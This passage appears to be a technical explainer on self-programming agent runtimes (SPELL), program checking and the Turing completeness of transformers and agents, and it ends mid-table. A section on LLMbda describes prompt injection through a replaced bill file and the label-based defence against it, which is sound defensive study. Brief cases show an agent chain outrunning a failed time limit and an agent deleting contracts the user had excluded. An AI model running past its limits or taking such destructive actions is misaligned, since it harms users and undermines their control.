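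Felleisen instead compared a language with a version of it that lacks some feature. The smaller language can express the feature if a translation can remove the feature without changing the rest of the program's structure, and the translated program terminates exactly when the original does. For example, a language with `while` loops can express `repeat s until e` as `s; while not e do s`. If removing the feature requires "a global reorganization of the entire program", the larger language is more expressive.

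A stricter version, macro-expressibility, requires one fixed template to translate every use of the feature. *Capturing the Future by Replaying the Past* (2017) illustrates the difference. A fixed template can replace `x += 1` with `x = x + 1`, but it can't turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, because the translation has to search the loop body and change every `continue` statement, which would otherwise skip the step that advances the counter. *Expressive power of one-shot control operators and coroutines* (2026) uses macro-expressibility to compare extensions of a Turing-complete language more finely than computability allows.

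O'Connor's universality proof depends on the kind of translation that Felleisen excludes. Felleisen points out in a footnote that a translation could encode a whole program as a number and then run an interpreter on that number. If such translations were allowed, any language that can compute every computable function could express any feature. O'Connor's proof treats a harness in much the same way, using coded states and the program Step. This is a sound way to prove that a policy is available, but it doesn't show how much a model would have to write or how easily it could make a mistake.

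One of Felleisen's examples is a procedure that handles transactions and counts them. In a language with assignment, the procedure keeps the count in a private variable and adds one each time. Without assignment, every part of the program that uses the procedure may have to pass in the current count and unpack the new one from the result. Felleisen conjectured that programs in more expressive languages contain fewer of these repeated patterns if they use the extra features in a sensible way. The paper doesn't exactly define "sensible" or "pattern", so this remains an informal claim supported by examples.

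An agent that counts its own turns can run into the same problem. A fixed harness can keep the count in one variable. In SPELL, each self-call starts with a fresh set of variables, and only what the program writes into the next prompt carries over. If a model makes one self-call per turn and is supposed to stop after 20 turns, it has to pass the count along every time, and a single omission loses it. SPELL reduces this kind of work by providing functions for common patterns. For instance, `!call-now` runs a tool, writes the result into the program's text and calls the model again.

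An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests how much the form of a system can matter. They compared an RLM with an agent that could also run code and call a model from that code, but received the user's text in its prompt instead of in a variable. This agent would have had to copy the text into its code to process it there. On questions that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list, with GPT-5 as the main model, the RLM scored 58.0 out of 100 and the other agent scored 28.4. The two systems also had different instructions, so the placement of the text may not account for the whole gap.

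Felleisen's definitions compare a language with its own extensions, and the paper leaves comparisons between arbitrary languages to later work, so the definitions do not rank SPELL against a harness written in Python. But they explain why proving that both can carry out the same policies does not show which one makes a particular policy easier to write.

### Programs that bind later turns

A model can also load a program that takes away its freedom in later turns. O'Connor notes that being an SPE state is a property of individual states, not of the evaluator as a whole. The seed is an SPE state, but a program loaded from it may wait for the model in a state that is not one. This happens whenever the program copies a harness that lacks SPE states, such as the ReAct harness for the README task.

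If a state y of a harness Y is not an SPE state, then its copy e(y) in the evaluator is not one either. Suppose e(y) were an SPE state. Then one completion could load any state of a copy of the evaluator, including any state of the copy of Y inside it. Since a state and its copy can load the same machines, y could also load Y, which would make y an SPE state of Y.

In O'Connor's extreme example, a harness has a single state and computes forever after any completion. A model can install a copy of this harness with one completion, and the next completion will have no effect, whatever it contains. Milder cases are common in ordinary work. SPELL's `leaf-llm` function, for example, sends a prompt to the same model and treats the reply as plain text. The model receiving the prompt can't write SPELL code or use tools, so it can influence the rest of the run only through what the calling program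 does with its answer.

The embedding proof shows that a model on a later turn can't distinguish its predecessor's program from a human-written harness that sends the same prompts, even if the same model wrote the program. The model also can't always escape the program by returning a better one, as the drafter and checker example showed.

O'Connor addresses this problem in the design of SPELL. One principle of the language is that the model should control what its program does, not merely write the source code. But a model often completes a program whose opening lines came from an earlier call, and its self-calls run code that another call will write. SPELL has two safeguards against accidents. Earlier tool calls do not run again when they appear in the opening lines of a new program, and the new program can't overwrite the variables of the program that called it. Neither prevents one turn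 from deliberately restricting the next.

A program can also partly restrict later turns. For example, an outer program might make a self-call, wait for the resulting program to finish, and then always call a reviewer. The model that answers the self-call can write any program, but it can't end the run, because the review comes next. Its program can put off the review only by never finishing. This turn does not start from an SPE state, because the evaluator has states that halt after every completion, and no completion here can load a copy of one. The same reason applies to the RLM whose code always leads to another main turn. The result is the same whether a person wrote the outer program as SPELL's initial program or a model wrote it on the previous turn.

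How much control the outer program has over the inner one also depends on the language. Felleisen's other main example is `abort`, an instruction that stops the whole program from anywhere inside it. He shows that adding `abort` to a purely functional version of Scheme makes the language more expressive. Without it, a module can stop the program only if every function that leads to the module passes along the rest of the computation as an argument, which the module can then discard. The language in O'Connor's proof has no `abort`, so whoever writes the outer program can count on the review happening if the inner program finishes. If the evaluator offered `abort`, the inner program could stop the run before the review began.

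## What happens under real limits, and can a program be checked before it runs?

The seed theorem assumes that a completion can be any program, however long, and that the evaluator has unlimited time and memory. No real system meets these assumptions. O'Connor does not work out how much of the theorem still holds without them, so the results below on output limits, longer programs and caps are inferences from the paper's definitions.

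### A limit on the length of a completion

A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens and a completion has at most N of them, the number of possible completions is

M = 1 + V + V^2 + … + V^N = (V^(N+1) − 1) / (V − 1)

Each completion leads to at most one next state, so Reach(x) contains at most M states. An SPE state must be able to load every state of a copy of the evaluator. An embedding is one-to-one, so the copy has as many states as the evaluator, which has infinitely many because a paused program can hold any whole number in a variable. Therefore, no state of the evaluator is an SPE state, and the seed theorem fails as stated.

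A finite number of completions does not always rule out SPE states. O'Connor's two-state machines had only two completions, and some of their states were SPE states. The problem arises when states outnumber completions, which happens early. A sample SPELL configuration for GPT-5.4 sets N to 32,768. If V is 100,000, then M is about 10^163,840, so one completion can carry about 544,000 bits, or 68 kilobytes. An evaluator whose paused programs can hold more data than this has more states than the model has completions.

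In practice, the loss is smaller than this suggests, because a model can run a policy without being able to load each of its states separately. The drafter-and-checker policy has more than M^2 states, one for every pair of draft and criticism. But its program is only a few dozen lines long, and once started, it produces those states itself as the drafts and criticisms arrive. So a weaker result still holds, namely that one completion can start any policy whose program fits into N tokens.

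The policies that don't fit are mainly those with a lot of patternless content. A short loop can build a prompt that repeats one word a million times, but a prompt with no pattern has to appear in the program more or less in full. There are V^(N+1) texts of N + 1 tokens and only about V^N completions, so unless programs can copy text from somewhere else, those that fit in one completion can produce at most about one in V of these texts as the next prompt, or one in 100,000 in this example.

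Under this limit, human and model authors are also no longer equivalent. A person can type in a million-token program and start the evaluator on it, but a model can't write that program in one completion. A limit on prompt length doesn't create this difference, because a harness and its copy send the same prompts.

### Longer programs, written in pieces

If the system has storage that lasts from one turn to the next, the model can write a long program in pieces. Each completion adds a piece to a file and calls the model again:

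```
append("program.txt", "(text of piece 2)")
self_call("(the plan) Pieces 1 and 2 are in program.txt. Write piece 3.")
```

The last completion turns the stored text into a program and runs it:

```
eval(parse(read_file("program.txt")))
```

Suppose the program has L tokens and each completion needs h tokens for the instructions around its piece. The model then needs L / (N − h) completions, rounded up, to write the program, and one more to run it. With N = 32,768 and h = 768, a program of 100,000 tokens takes five completions. Every program has finite length, so the seed can still lead to every state of the evaluator, but in a finite number of turns instead of one. No fixed number of turns is enough for all programs, because k completions can distinguish at most M^k cases.

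This requires more of the model than the original theorem did. Each prompt must include the plan and enough of the earlier pieces for the next piece to fit. If each completion is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all five are correct 95% of the time, but a program that needs 100 completions succeeds only 37% of the time. The model must also keep to the plan, since on any turn it could write a program that does something else. The extra turns also involve prompts that the intended harness would never send, so the copy is exact only once the assembled program starts.

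### Caps on calls, time and money

Suppose the system allows T model calls per run. A state then consists of a paused program and the number of calls left, and every completion reduces that number by one. A program that would otherwise call the model forever makes exactly T calls when it starts with all T left, so its copy would have to make T calls too. But any state that a completion can load has at most T − 1 calls left, so there are again no SPE states under this cap. The same argument works for a cap on time or money if every call uses at least some fixed amount.

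The seed uses one of the T calls, which leaves T − 1 for the policy the model writes. A policy that always finishes within T − 1 calls behaves as it would without the cap. A longer policy stops early, as it would if a person had written it. By O'Connor's criterion, the cap counts as fixed orchestration policy on the turn when it takes effect, because no completion on that turn can lead to another state.

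In O'Connor's main comparison runs with GPT-5.4, no task reached its spending cap. The most expensive command-line task cost $2.66, under a cap of $5 per task, and the most expensive software repair cost $2.57, under a cap of $10. A time limit ended five of the 240 command-line runs, and a recursion limit ended three of the 900 repair runs.

Recursion limits matter more in SPELL than in an ordinary loop. SPELL evaluates each turn's program inside the previous turn's program, so each turn in a chain of self-calls adds a level of recursion, and a limit on depth also limits the number of turns. In one trial of concurrent agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to pass a message along a chain of three agents, but the chain kept growing. The 15-minute time limit was not working in that batch, and the run continued for 37 minutes before it reached the recursion limit of 80.

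### Computing power and permission

Turing completeness gives an evaluator no power to act on the outside world. The language in O'Connor's proof has model calls, quotation and `eval`, but no tools. A program in this language could simulate a file system and delete the simulated README.md, but the real file would stay on the user's disk. Access to files, networks and accounts comes only from functions that people add to the evaluator.

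SPELL puts these functions into groups called effect namespaces. Functions for text and arithmetic are always available, but an agent has only the effect namespaces that its configuration file lists. For example, `io-read` contains functions for reading files, `io-write` for changing them, and `io-exec` for running shell commands. An agent that explores a codebase can have `io-read` without the other two. If the model calls a function from a missing namespace, the evaluator finds nothing under that name and returns an error. Longer or cleverer code doesn't help, because the evaluator looks up its names in the same list.

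How much the boundary restricts an agent depends on what the functions inside it can do. A shell command can read and write files, so an agent with `io-exec` may be able to do both without the other two namespaces, unless the operating system prevents it. A configuration can also give an agent named helpers with namespaces of their own. A read-only agent could then change files by sending a request to a helper with write access.

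Computing power also affects how much damage an agent can do with the access it has. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of systems that are unexpectedly programmable, points out that many security flaws are hard to exploit blindly, but an attacker who can insert a program into the system can use it to work out what to do next.

O'Connor argues that self-programmed execution is not inherently more dangerous than other ways of letting a model use tools, because the agent has only the capabilities the runtime exposes. But it can make accidents and misuse worse when those capabilities are dangerous. The model's program chooses what to keep, summarize or remove from the context, so users have less direct control over the information that guides the model's later actions.

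For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy a folder but leave the contracts alone. If the first program summarizes the task for the next prompt and omits the exception, the next completion may delete the contracts. The agent has permission to delete files, so the namespace check does not prevent this. A fixed loop that keeps the whole record would show the model the original instruction again.

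### Why there is no general checker

Before running a model's program, a user might want to know whether it will stop, or whether it will call the model again and cost more money. Consider this program:

```
n := 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n := n + 2
self_call("Explain why this number matters: " + n)
```

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever without calling the model; otherwise, it finds the smallest counterexample and then calls the model. A checker therefore has to settle the conjecture to correctly decide whether these four lines ever call the model.

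In fact, no checker can be right about every program, even if it is allowed to take as long as it likes before answering. Suppose there were a program called Stops that always finished and correctly reported whether any given program stops. In a Turing-complete language, we could then write this program, D:

```
D:
    if Stops(source code of D) = "yes": loop forever
    else:                               stop
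```

Suppose a program called Stops could correctly determine whether any given program eventually stops. We could then write a program D that runs Stops on D's own source code. A program can refer to its own source code, and SPELL has a special form for this. If Stops returns "yes", D loops forever, and if it returns "no", D stops. Either answer is wrong, so Stops cannot exist. This result is called the undecidability of the halting problem.

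It follows that no general procedure can determine whether a program will call the model again. For any ordinary program A that makes no model calls, we can write:

```
run A
self_call("A has finished.")
```

This program calls the model if and only if A stops. A procedure that could always predict whether it makes that call would therefore solve the halting problem. If we replace the last line with an instruction to delete a file, the same argument shows that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever delete one.

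Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes the loss of general provability as the tradeoff for using a Turing-complete language. The tradeoff is the same whether a person or a model writes the programs.

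Self-calls add a separate difficulty because they run code that the model hasn't written yet. Even a perfect checker could not examine that code in advance, so it would have to run again at every self-call.

Finite memory makes it possible only in principle to decide whether a program will halt. On a machine with b bits of memory, a program that receives no outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^b steps. For only 1,000 bits, that is about 10^301 steps.

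### What a checker can still do

These results rule out a procedure that correctly answers yes or no for every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". Many useful programs are also easy to analyze. The drafter-and-checker program, for example, never returns to an earlier kind of state, so it makes at most three model calls, whatever the completions are.

A checker can also reject every program it can't verify, including some harmless ones. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe two systems that check model-written code with the type systems of Haskell and Scala. A type system assigns each part of a program a type, which limits how that part can be used, and rejects programs that break those limits. In the Haskell system, the limits can cover which tools the code may use and where its data may go. On one benchmark, that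 system completed 15 of 21 tasks without its security policies and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks required data flows that no secure policy would allow, so not all of the loss came from rejecting harmless programs.

Another option is to ask what a program does within a limited number of steps. Whether it calls the model within its first million steps is decidable, because we can run it for that many steps and see. To simulate the program past its first call, we have to supply the model's responses. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter for their agent language, LLMbda, that takes a step limit and a function that supplies each response. They proved that if the responses follow the model's probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution given by the language's definition. SPELL also has a testing mode that replaces the model with prepared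 responses.

But each simulation covers only one sequence of responses, and k calls with M possible completions each allow up to M^k sequences. A simulation must also avoid real effects. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, first tests its program on an artificial copy of its environment and runs it on the real one only if the test succeeds. The test does not reveal violations of the information-flow rules.

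*Surprisingly Turing-Complete* notes that it can be easy to prove that programs in a language that is not Turing complete will terminate, use limited resources or match another implementation. Liu's agent language, for example, excludes unlimited loops so that every loop is guaranteed to end. But one convenient feature can accidentally make a restricted language Turing complete and undo such guarantees. According to the same catalogue, even repeated find-and-replace commands in a text editor are usually Turing complete.

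### Can a finite set of tests be enough?

Programmers often rely on tests when they can't prove a program correct. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studied when tests can give certainty. In Lu's setting, an agent learns a yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher for the answers to particular inputs. The agent should eventually be able to stop asking and rely on its own program for every future input.

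This is possible if the agent knows enough about the possible rules. In one of Lu's examples, the inputs are whole numbers, and the rule adds some of the last three binary digits and returns 1 if the sum is odd. Suppose the true rule uses the last two digits. The inputs 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) then give the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right gives the same three answers, but the two rules disagree on the input 1. Testing 6 added no information, because the answers for 3 and 5 determine the answer for 6 under every rule in this family. If the agent tests 1 instead of 6, it can identify the rule and be certain of the answer for every whole number.

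For arbitrary programs, Lu proved that no general procedure can find a sufficient set of tests. The proof needs only two programs, both of which always finish. One returns 0 for every input. The other is

h(t) = 1 if program A stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a procedure could always return a finite list of inputs that reveals a difference between two programs whenever there is one. We could run h on every input in the list. If any result were 1, we would know that A stops. If every result were 0, the two programs would have to agree on all inputs, so A would never stop. We could therefore use the procedure to solve the halting problem.

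The difficulty comes from programs that might be equivalent. If two programs differ on some input, we can find the difference by trying one input after another, but if they don't differ, the search never ends.

The same problem arises when a model rewrites an orchestration program. For example, a model might propose a shorter version of the drafter and checker that handles the replies "OK" and "It omits renaming." as the original does, but handles "OK." with a period differently. A person might well think of the missing test for this pair, but Lu's result means that no procedure can find the missing test for every pair. Certifying a rewrite therefore has to use further knowledge about the programs, such as a proof that they belong to a simple family.

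### Guarantees from the evaluator

One can prove that the evaluator enforces a rule on every program it runs, instead of checking each program. Garby and colleagues did this with LLMbda to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions in text that the agent should only read, such as a web page.

When an LLMbda program receives a response from the model, the evaluator parses it as code and runs it, much as it does in a self-call. Every value has a label for its source. In the simplest examples, a label can include U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. The evaluator combines labels as it computes, so text built from a trusted greeting and an untrusted name is untrusted. If a program enters a branch because of a secret, anything it produces there is secret too. Functions that affect the outside world can check the labels before they act. For instance,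 `send_email` can refuse an untrusted subject or body.

A program can reveal a secret by not doing something, so decisions need particular care. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret value is true, it then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks for x. Labeling the conversation secret after the second message would not prevent the leak, because when the secret is false there is no second message, so the conversation stays public and the answer reveals the secret. LLMbda therefore stops the program when it tries to send the second message.

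The main theorem concerns an observer who can see only values up to a certain label. Take two runs that start with the same visible data but different hidden data, and let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that they finish with the visible result q. These may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish. The theorem guarantees that there is a third set of probabilities ω(q), also with a total of at most 1, such that

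μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

For example, suppose the first run returns A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and the second returns A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.5. Setting ω to 0.5 for both results satisfies the condition. If both runs always finish, their probabilities must be identical, so the observer learns nothing about the hidden data. In general,

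½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2

where d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that the two runs never finish. In the example these are 0.2 and 0.1, and both sides equal 0.15.

The theorem holds for every LLMbda program, including programs that generate and run further code. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the evaluator tracks labels during the run and stops the program at a forbidden step, rather than predicting what the program will do. The LLMbda theorem also allows hidden data to affect whether a run finishes, so it doesn't solve the halting problem or limit the resources a run can use.

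Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file. LLMbda has an operation, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, but endorsement does weaken the protection against untrusted instructions. The damage is small if the program accepts only a few values. For example, if it sorts an email into one of eight fixed categories, an attacker can influence at most three bits of the result.

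On a benchmark of banking tasks, attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, the agent resisted this attack but completed fewer legitimate tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 30 of 48 instead of 36.

The guarantee also depends on developers labeling every data source correctly and putting checks on every sensitive function. If they mislabel a web page as trusted, the evaluator will enforce the wrong policy without raising an error. The formal language treats all data sources as part of the program, and Garby and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of external tools to later work.

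## How does this differ from proofs that language models or agents are Turing complete?

The evaluator in O'Connor's theorem is Turing complete because it can run any program. This doesn't depend on the model, so the theorem holds even for one that answers every prompt with "hello". Several other papers prove that a language model, or an agent built around one, is Turing complete. In most of them, the model itself has to carry out steps of the computation, so the results depend on its weights, prompt and accuracy.

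### Transformers built for a given machine

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Training normally sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but a mathematician can also choose them by hand. Pérez and colleagues did this in 2019 to prove that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. They chose the weights to fit the given machine, without any training, so the transformer gets every step right by design.

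*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares what this proof and others like it assume about memory. In the construction by Pérez and colleagues, the network calculates with unlimited precision, and after t steps on an input of n tokens it can read all n + t tokens at once. A deployed model has a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that such proofs describe a family of transformers, with larger ones for longer inputs, and do not show that any single deployed system is Turing complete.

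The transformers in these proofs can be compared to Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. If a Turing machine solves a yes-or-no problem in T(n) steps, then for each input length n there is a circuit with roughly T(n)² gates that solves it. But each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so no single circuit solves the problem for all inputs. Although a hand-built transformer may use the same weights at every length, it needs more memory and numerical precision as the run goes on, which a deployed model can't provide.

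A model with a fixed context window has the same limit as any machine with finite memory. If it always picks the most probable next token and reads only the last W tokens, a run that doesn't stop must eventually produce the same W tokens again and then repeat itself forever. A Turing machine can avoid such a cycle by writing on fresh tape.

### How the surrounding software changes the result

The system around the model can remove this limit. Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as a fixed transformer, a rule for picking tokens, and a context manager, the software that determines which tokens enter the window. They found that the context manager can affect the system's computational power more than the transformer does.

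One kind of manager replaces a full window with a summary and then continues through the input. Such a system has constant memory, however long the input is. For example, it can't always check whether two long texts separated by a "#" are identical. There are more possible first texts than possible summaries, so some different first texts must leave the system in the same state when it reaches the "#".

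Another kind of proof treats the text as a queue. The model reads the tokens at the front, the manager adds the model's new token at the back, and the front token drops out. The queue never grows, so the system's memory is limited to the length of the input. If the model can produce two tokens at a time, the queue can grow, and the system can be Turing complete.

Finally, a manager that can run Python programs makes the whole system Turing complete regardless of the transformer. O'Connor's evaluator is this kind of manager, so the theorem does not depend on the model.

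### An existing model as a table of rules

Other researchers started from an existing model and looked for a prompt. According to Cui and colleagues, Schuurmans connected a fixed language model to an outside memory in 2023 and found by experiment that it could carry out each one-step operation of a Turing-complete language. But parsers, programs that search the model's output for set patterns, did part of the computation. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) considered this a weakness and removed the parsers.

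Schuurmans and colleagues replaced them with the queue described above, which behaves like a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it looks up the rule for the first few symbols (two in the version they used), adds that rule's output to the back of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

To simulate a Turing machine, the queue must hold the machine's tape and record which square the machine is working on. In the following example, parentheses mark that square. Three rules are enough to move the parentheses one square to the left.

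| Queue | Rule that applies | Added at the back |
|---|---|---|
| A B (C) D | Neither of the first two is marked: copy the first | A |
| B (C) D A | The second is marked: copy the first and mark it | (B) |
| (C) D A (B) | The first is marked: copy it without the mark | C |
| D A (B) C | | |

The queue is circular, so D A B C still represents the tape A B C D, with the mark moved from C to B. Moving the mark right is much harder because the system reads the symbol to the right of the one it is rewriting, but not the one to the left. Schuurmans and colleagues solved this by sending several kinds of marker around the whole queue, some faster than others, until one reaches the correct position. With n symbols in the queue, a move left takes n − 1 steps (99 when n = 100), and a move right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 (980,201 when n = 100).

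They applied this method to a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The resulting Lag system has an alphabet of 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. They then wrote a single system prompt, a fixed text that accompanies every call, for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the prompted model applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

If the model is deterministic and each output depends only on the prompt and two symbols, then a model that is right in all 2,027 test cases is right at every step of every run, however long. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the user chooses only the starting queue, which contains the program to run. The queue must be able to grow without limit, but the model never needs to read more than the prompt and two symbols at each step.

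The model does only what a lookup table with 2,027 entries could do, but it has to do so without error. If it made one random error per million steps, even a single move to the right on a queue of 100 symbols would succeed only about 38% of the time.

### Why one transformer fails where an agent succeeds

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with finite precision is Turing complete. The result holds for any weights, inputs of any length and as much intermediate reasoning as the transformer needs, provided its arithmetic keeps only q decimal places.

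For example, consider the sum that starts with 1 and continues with k copies of "+1", whose value is k + 1. The transformer loses track of long sums for two reasons:

- It encodes the distance between tokens as angles. Because it rounds these angles, the code repeats after some number C of positions.
- It combines information from earlier tokens in a weighted average. When there are enough identical blocks, either the extra ones get a weight of exactly zero, or the total used to scale the weights overflows and all the weights become zero.

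In both cases, the transformer writes the same text for k copies of "+1" as for k − C copies, although the correct answers differ by C. The intermediate reasoning is also the same for both sums, so more of it doesn't help. The argument works for any task in which repeating some block gives a different answer each time.

Exact arithmetic avoids this failure but leads to another. Qiao and colleagues showed that if a transformer has L layers, changing one token early in an input of length n changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. But changing a single symbol in an arithmetic problem can change the answer, so the transformer can't always prefer the right token to the runner-up by a fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether such a transformer could be Turing complete without that margin.

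They then proved a positive result for an agent with a memory, two finite-precision transformers and four simple tools. The memory holds the tape of a Turing machine, with the machine's current state written just before the square it is reading. Suppose the memory contains 1 ⟨2⟩ 1 0, meaning the machine is in state 2 and reading the second 1. One tool cuts out 1 ⟨2⟩ 1. If the machine's rule is to write 0, move right and enter state 3, the execution transformer returns 1 0 ⟨3⟩. Another tool puts this back, so the memory becomes 1 0 ⟨3⟩ 0. Before each step, the decision transformer checks whether the machine has reached its halting state.

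The tools are the same for every machine and run in time proportional to the length of their input. The weights differ for each machine, and the transformers are wider for machines with more states and symbols. So this is another proof that suitable weights exist, and it does not cover models already trained. The construction also doesn't fit entirely within a fixed context window. The execution transformer reads only a short piece, but the decision transformer reads the whole memory at every step, even though it only has to find one symbol.

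### How much text must the model read at once?

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies active context, the longest text the model has to read at any one time. The model can write two special instructions. A "call" sets the current text aside and starts a new one that contains only a sub-question. A "return" discards that new text and passes its answer back. Zhang and colleagues' similarly named recursive language models write code, whereas this model writes only questions and answers.

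Let S(n) be the limit on active context for inputs of length n, with S(n) ≥ n so that the input fits. Yang and colleagues proved that a recursive model with active context S(n) can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in 2^S(n) steps, up to constant factors, including in the exponent.

This is because the model can work out a long computation one square at a time. To find the symbol in square i after step t, it only needs to know squares i − 1, i and i + 1 after step t − 1, including whether the machine was at one of them. The model calls itself once for each of these three squares, which leads to calls about step t − 2, and so on back to the input. Each text contains only the input, the numbers i and t, and a few answers. For a computation of a million steps, i and t each take only about 20 binary digits.

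The theorem does not limit the depth of the calls or the total number of tokens. If every question leads to three more and the model never reuses an answer, 40 steps of the original machine could take 3^40 questions, or about 10^19. The theorem also assumes an idealised form of attention and a numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of S(n), so by the standard of Cui and colleagues it is about a family of transformers.

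Which problems a model can solve depends on the depth of its calls. Without calls, a model with active context S(n) can solve only problems that take at most roughly S(n)² steps. With calls to a fixed depth, it can solve everything a Turing machine can solve using S(n) squares of memory. Summarization lets it solve the same problems, and no other method that keeps the work in a single text does better.

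This is compatible with the finding by Cui and colleagues that summarization gives only constant memory, because the two papers make different assumptions about the window. Cui and colleagues keep it fixed as the input grows, while Yang and colleagues let it grow with the input. Summarization can look very weak or very strong depending on this assumption.

Yang and colleagues also proved that more elaborate controllers offer no further advantage. If each call stores at most L(n) symbols, the system can solve only problems solvable in about 2^L(n) steps, provided that its models and tools need no more than that. The agent built by Qiao and colleagues is consistent with this limit because L includes text that the controller holds outside the prompt. That agent's memory contains the whole tape, so its L grows with the tape. L can also grow in O'Connor's evaluator, since a paused program can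 hold any amount of data.

### The order of the quantifiers

These results differ most in what they say exists, and in what one has to fix beforehand.

| Result | Form of the claim | What the model must do correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | For every machine, there exist weights | Every step of the simulation |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | For this model, there exists a prompt that works for every machine | Apply 2,027 rules |
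| Qiao and colleagues, one transformer | There are tasks on which all finite-precision weights fail for some input | Answer inputs of every length |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | There exist tools such that, for every machine, there exist weights | Apply the machine's rules and detect its halting state |
| Yang and colleagues | For every problem within the time limit, there exist weights | Split each question and combine the answers |
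| O'Connor | For every computable policy, there exists a completion | Nothing |

If, for every Turing machine, there are weights that let a transformer simulate it, then there are weights for a universal one, and that single transformer can run every other Turing machine from its description. But proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that a particular trained model has them.

Lu draws a similar distinction for learning. For each rule in a known family, some program has the right answers built in, but a learner that starts without them still has to find out which program to use.

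None of these kinds of claim implies another. For example, someone could choose a transformer's weights so that it always answers "hello". The theorems about suitable weights would still be true, and so would O'Connor's theorem with this model attached, but no prompt could make this model apply the 2,027 rules.

The Gemini result doesn't imply O'Connor's either. In the queue system, a completion goes to the back of the queue, while the next prompt comes from the front. If the queue has at least three symbols, the two that the model reads next are already in place, so the completion doesn't affect them. If it has only two, the completion can't change the first of the next two. By O'Connor's definitions, this system has no SPE states, even though it is Turing complete. Conversely, some of O'Connor's two-state machines have SPE states, but a machine with only two states can compute very little.

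The Gemini result does not establish the theorem proved by Pérez and colleagues. If a prompt makes Gemini simulate every machine, then suitable weights exist, namely Gemini's own, but only for a system that has the queue. The transformer in their proof has no queue and keeps the whole run in its window.

### Which results bear on a deployed model?

Someone who wants to rely on a deployed model needs to know how often it completes a given kind of task with its actual prompt and settings. Theorems showing that suitable weights exist don't address this, because training may never find those weights. As Cui and colleagues point out, Turing completeness concerns whether a system can compute a function at all, not whether a model can learn a solution or use it robustly.

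The work with Gemini comes closest, since it tested a particular model on every case that could arise. It supports a strong conclusion about gemini-1.5-pro-001 with that prompt and greedy decoding. A new version, a different prompt or random sampling would require another test. The conclusion also doesn't extend to ordinary work, where there are far too many possible prompts to check.

The impossibility theorem applies to every finite-precision transformer of the kind Qiao and colleagues define, but its proof guarantees an error only on enormous inputs. The repeated block must occur more than 10^(2q) times, where q is the number of decimal places the arithmetic keeps. With six decimal places, that is more than a trillion times. Real models fail on much shorter inputs and for other reasons. Qiao and colleagues gave GLM4.5-air 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators, and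 it answered 73% of them correctly in a single response.

Running the same model as an agent raised accuracy to 83%. One call chose the next operation, another computed it, and software wrote the result back into the expression. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as invalid formatting rose from 11 to 90. On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was more accurate than a single response by 35 percentage points with GLM4.5-air, 23 with Llama3.1-8B and 18 with Qwen3-8B. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, because each extra call can introduce a mistake.

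Some of the agent's advantage may come from a larger total token budget, because it could use up to 512 tokens in each of its many calls, while a single response could use at most 1,024.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well training can produce the behaviour that their theorem allows. They trained a small transformer to reproduce an exact solver's search through positions in Go on a 4×4 board, using calls and returns. As the theory predicts, this saved a great deal of context. On new positions like those in training, the recursive model never had to read more than 54 tokens at a time, while a model that wrote everything in one text needed up to 16,356. The recursive model reproduced 91.8% of these searches without error, but only 38.5% of searches longer than those it had seen in training. The other model reproduced 1.0% of the longer searches.

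## Why does the theorem not say what a given model will write?

By O'Connor's theorem, every computable policy has at least one completion that installs it. To predict what a particular model will do, we also need the probability that the model writes such a completion. This comes from M(q), the distribution over completions that the model M gives for the prompt q, which O'Connor's proof never uses. From the seed x₀, whose prompt is q, the probability that the next state is t is

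P(t) = Σ M(q)(c)

where the sum covers every completion c with h(x₀, c) = t. For t to be reachable, the sum only needs to have at least one term. That term could be 1, 10^-100 or zero.

### Three models with the same seed

Suppose we give the same seed program to three imaginary models. Its prompt asks for a program that carries out the user's task, and each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

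| Task | Halting model | Looping model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
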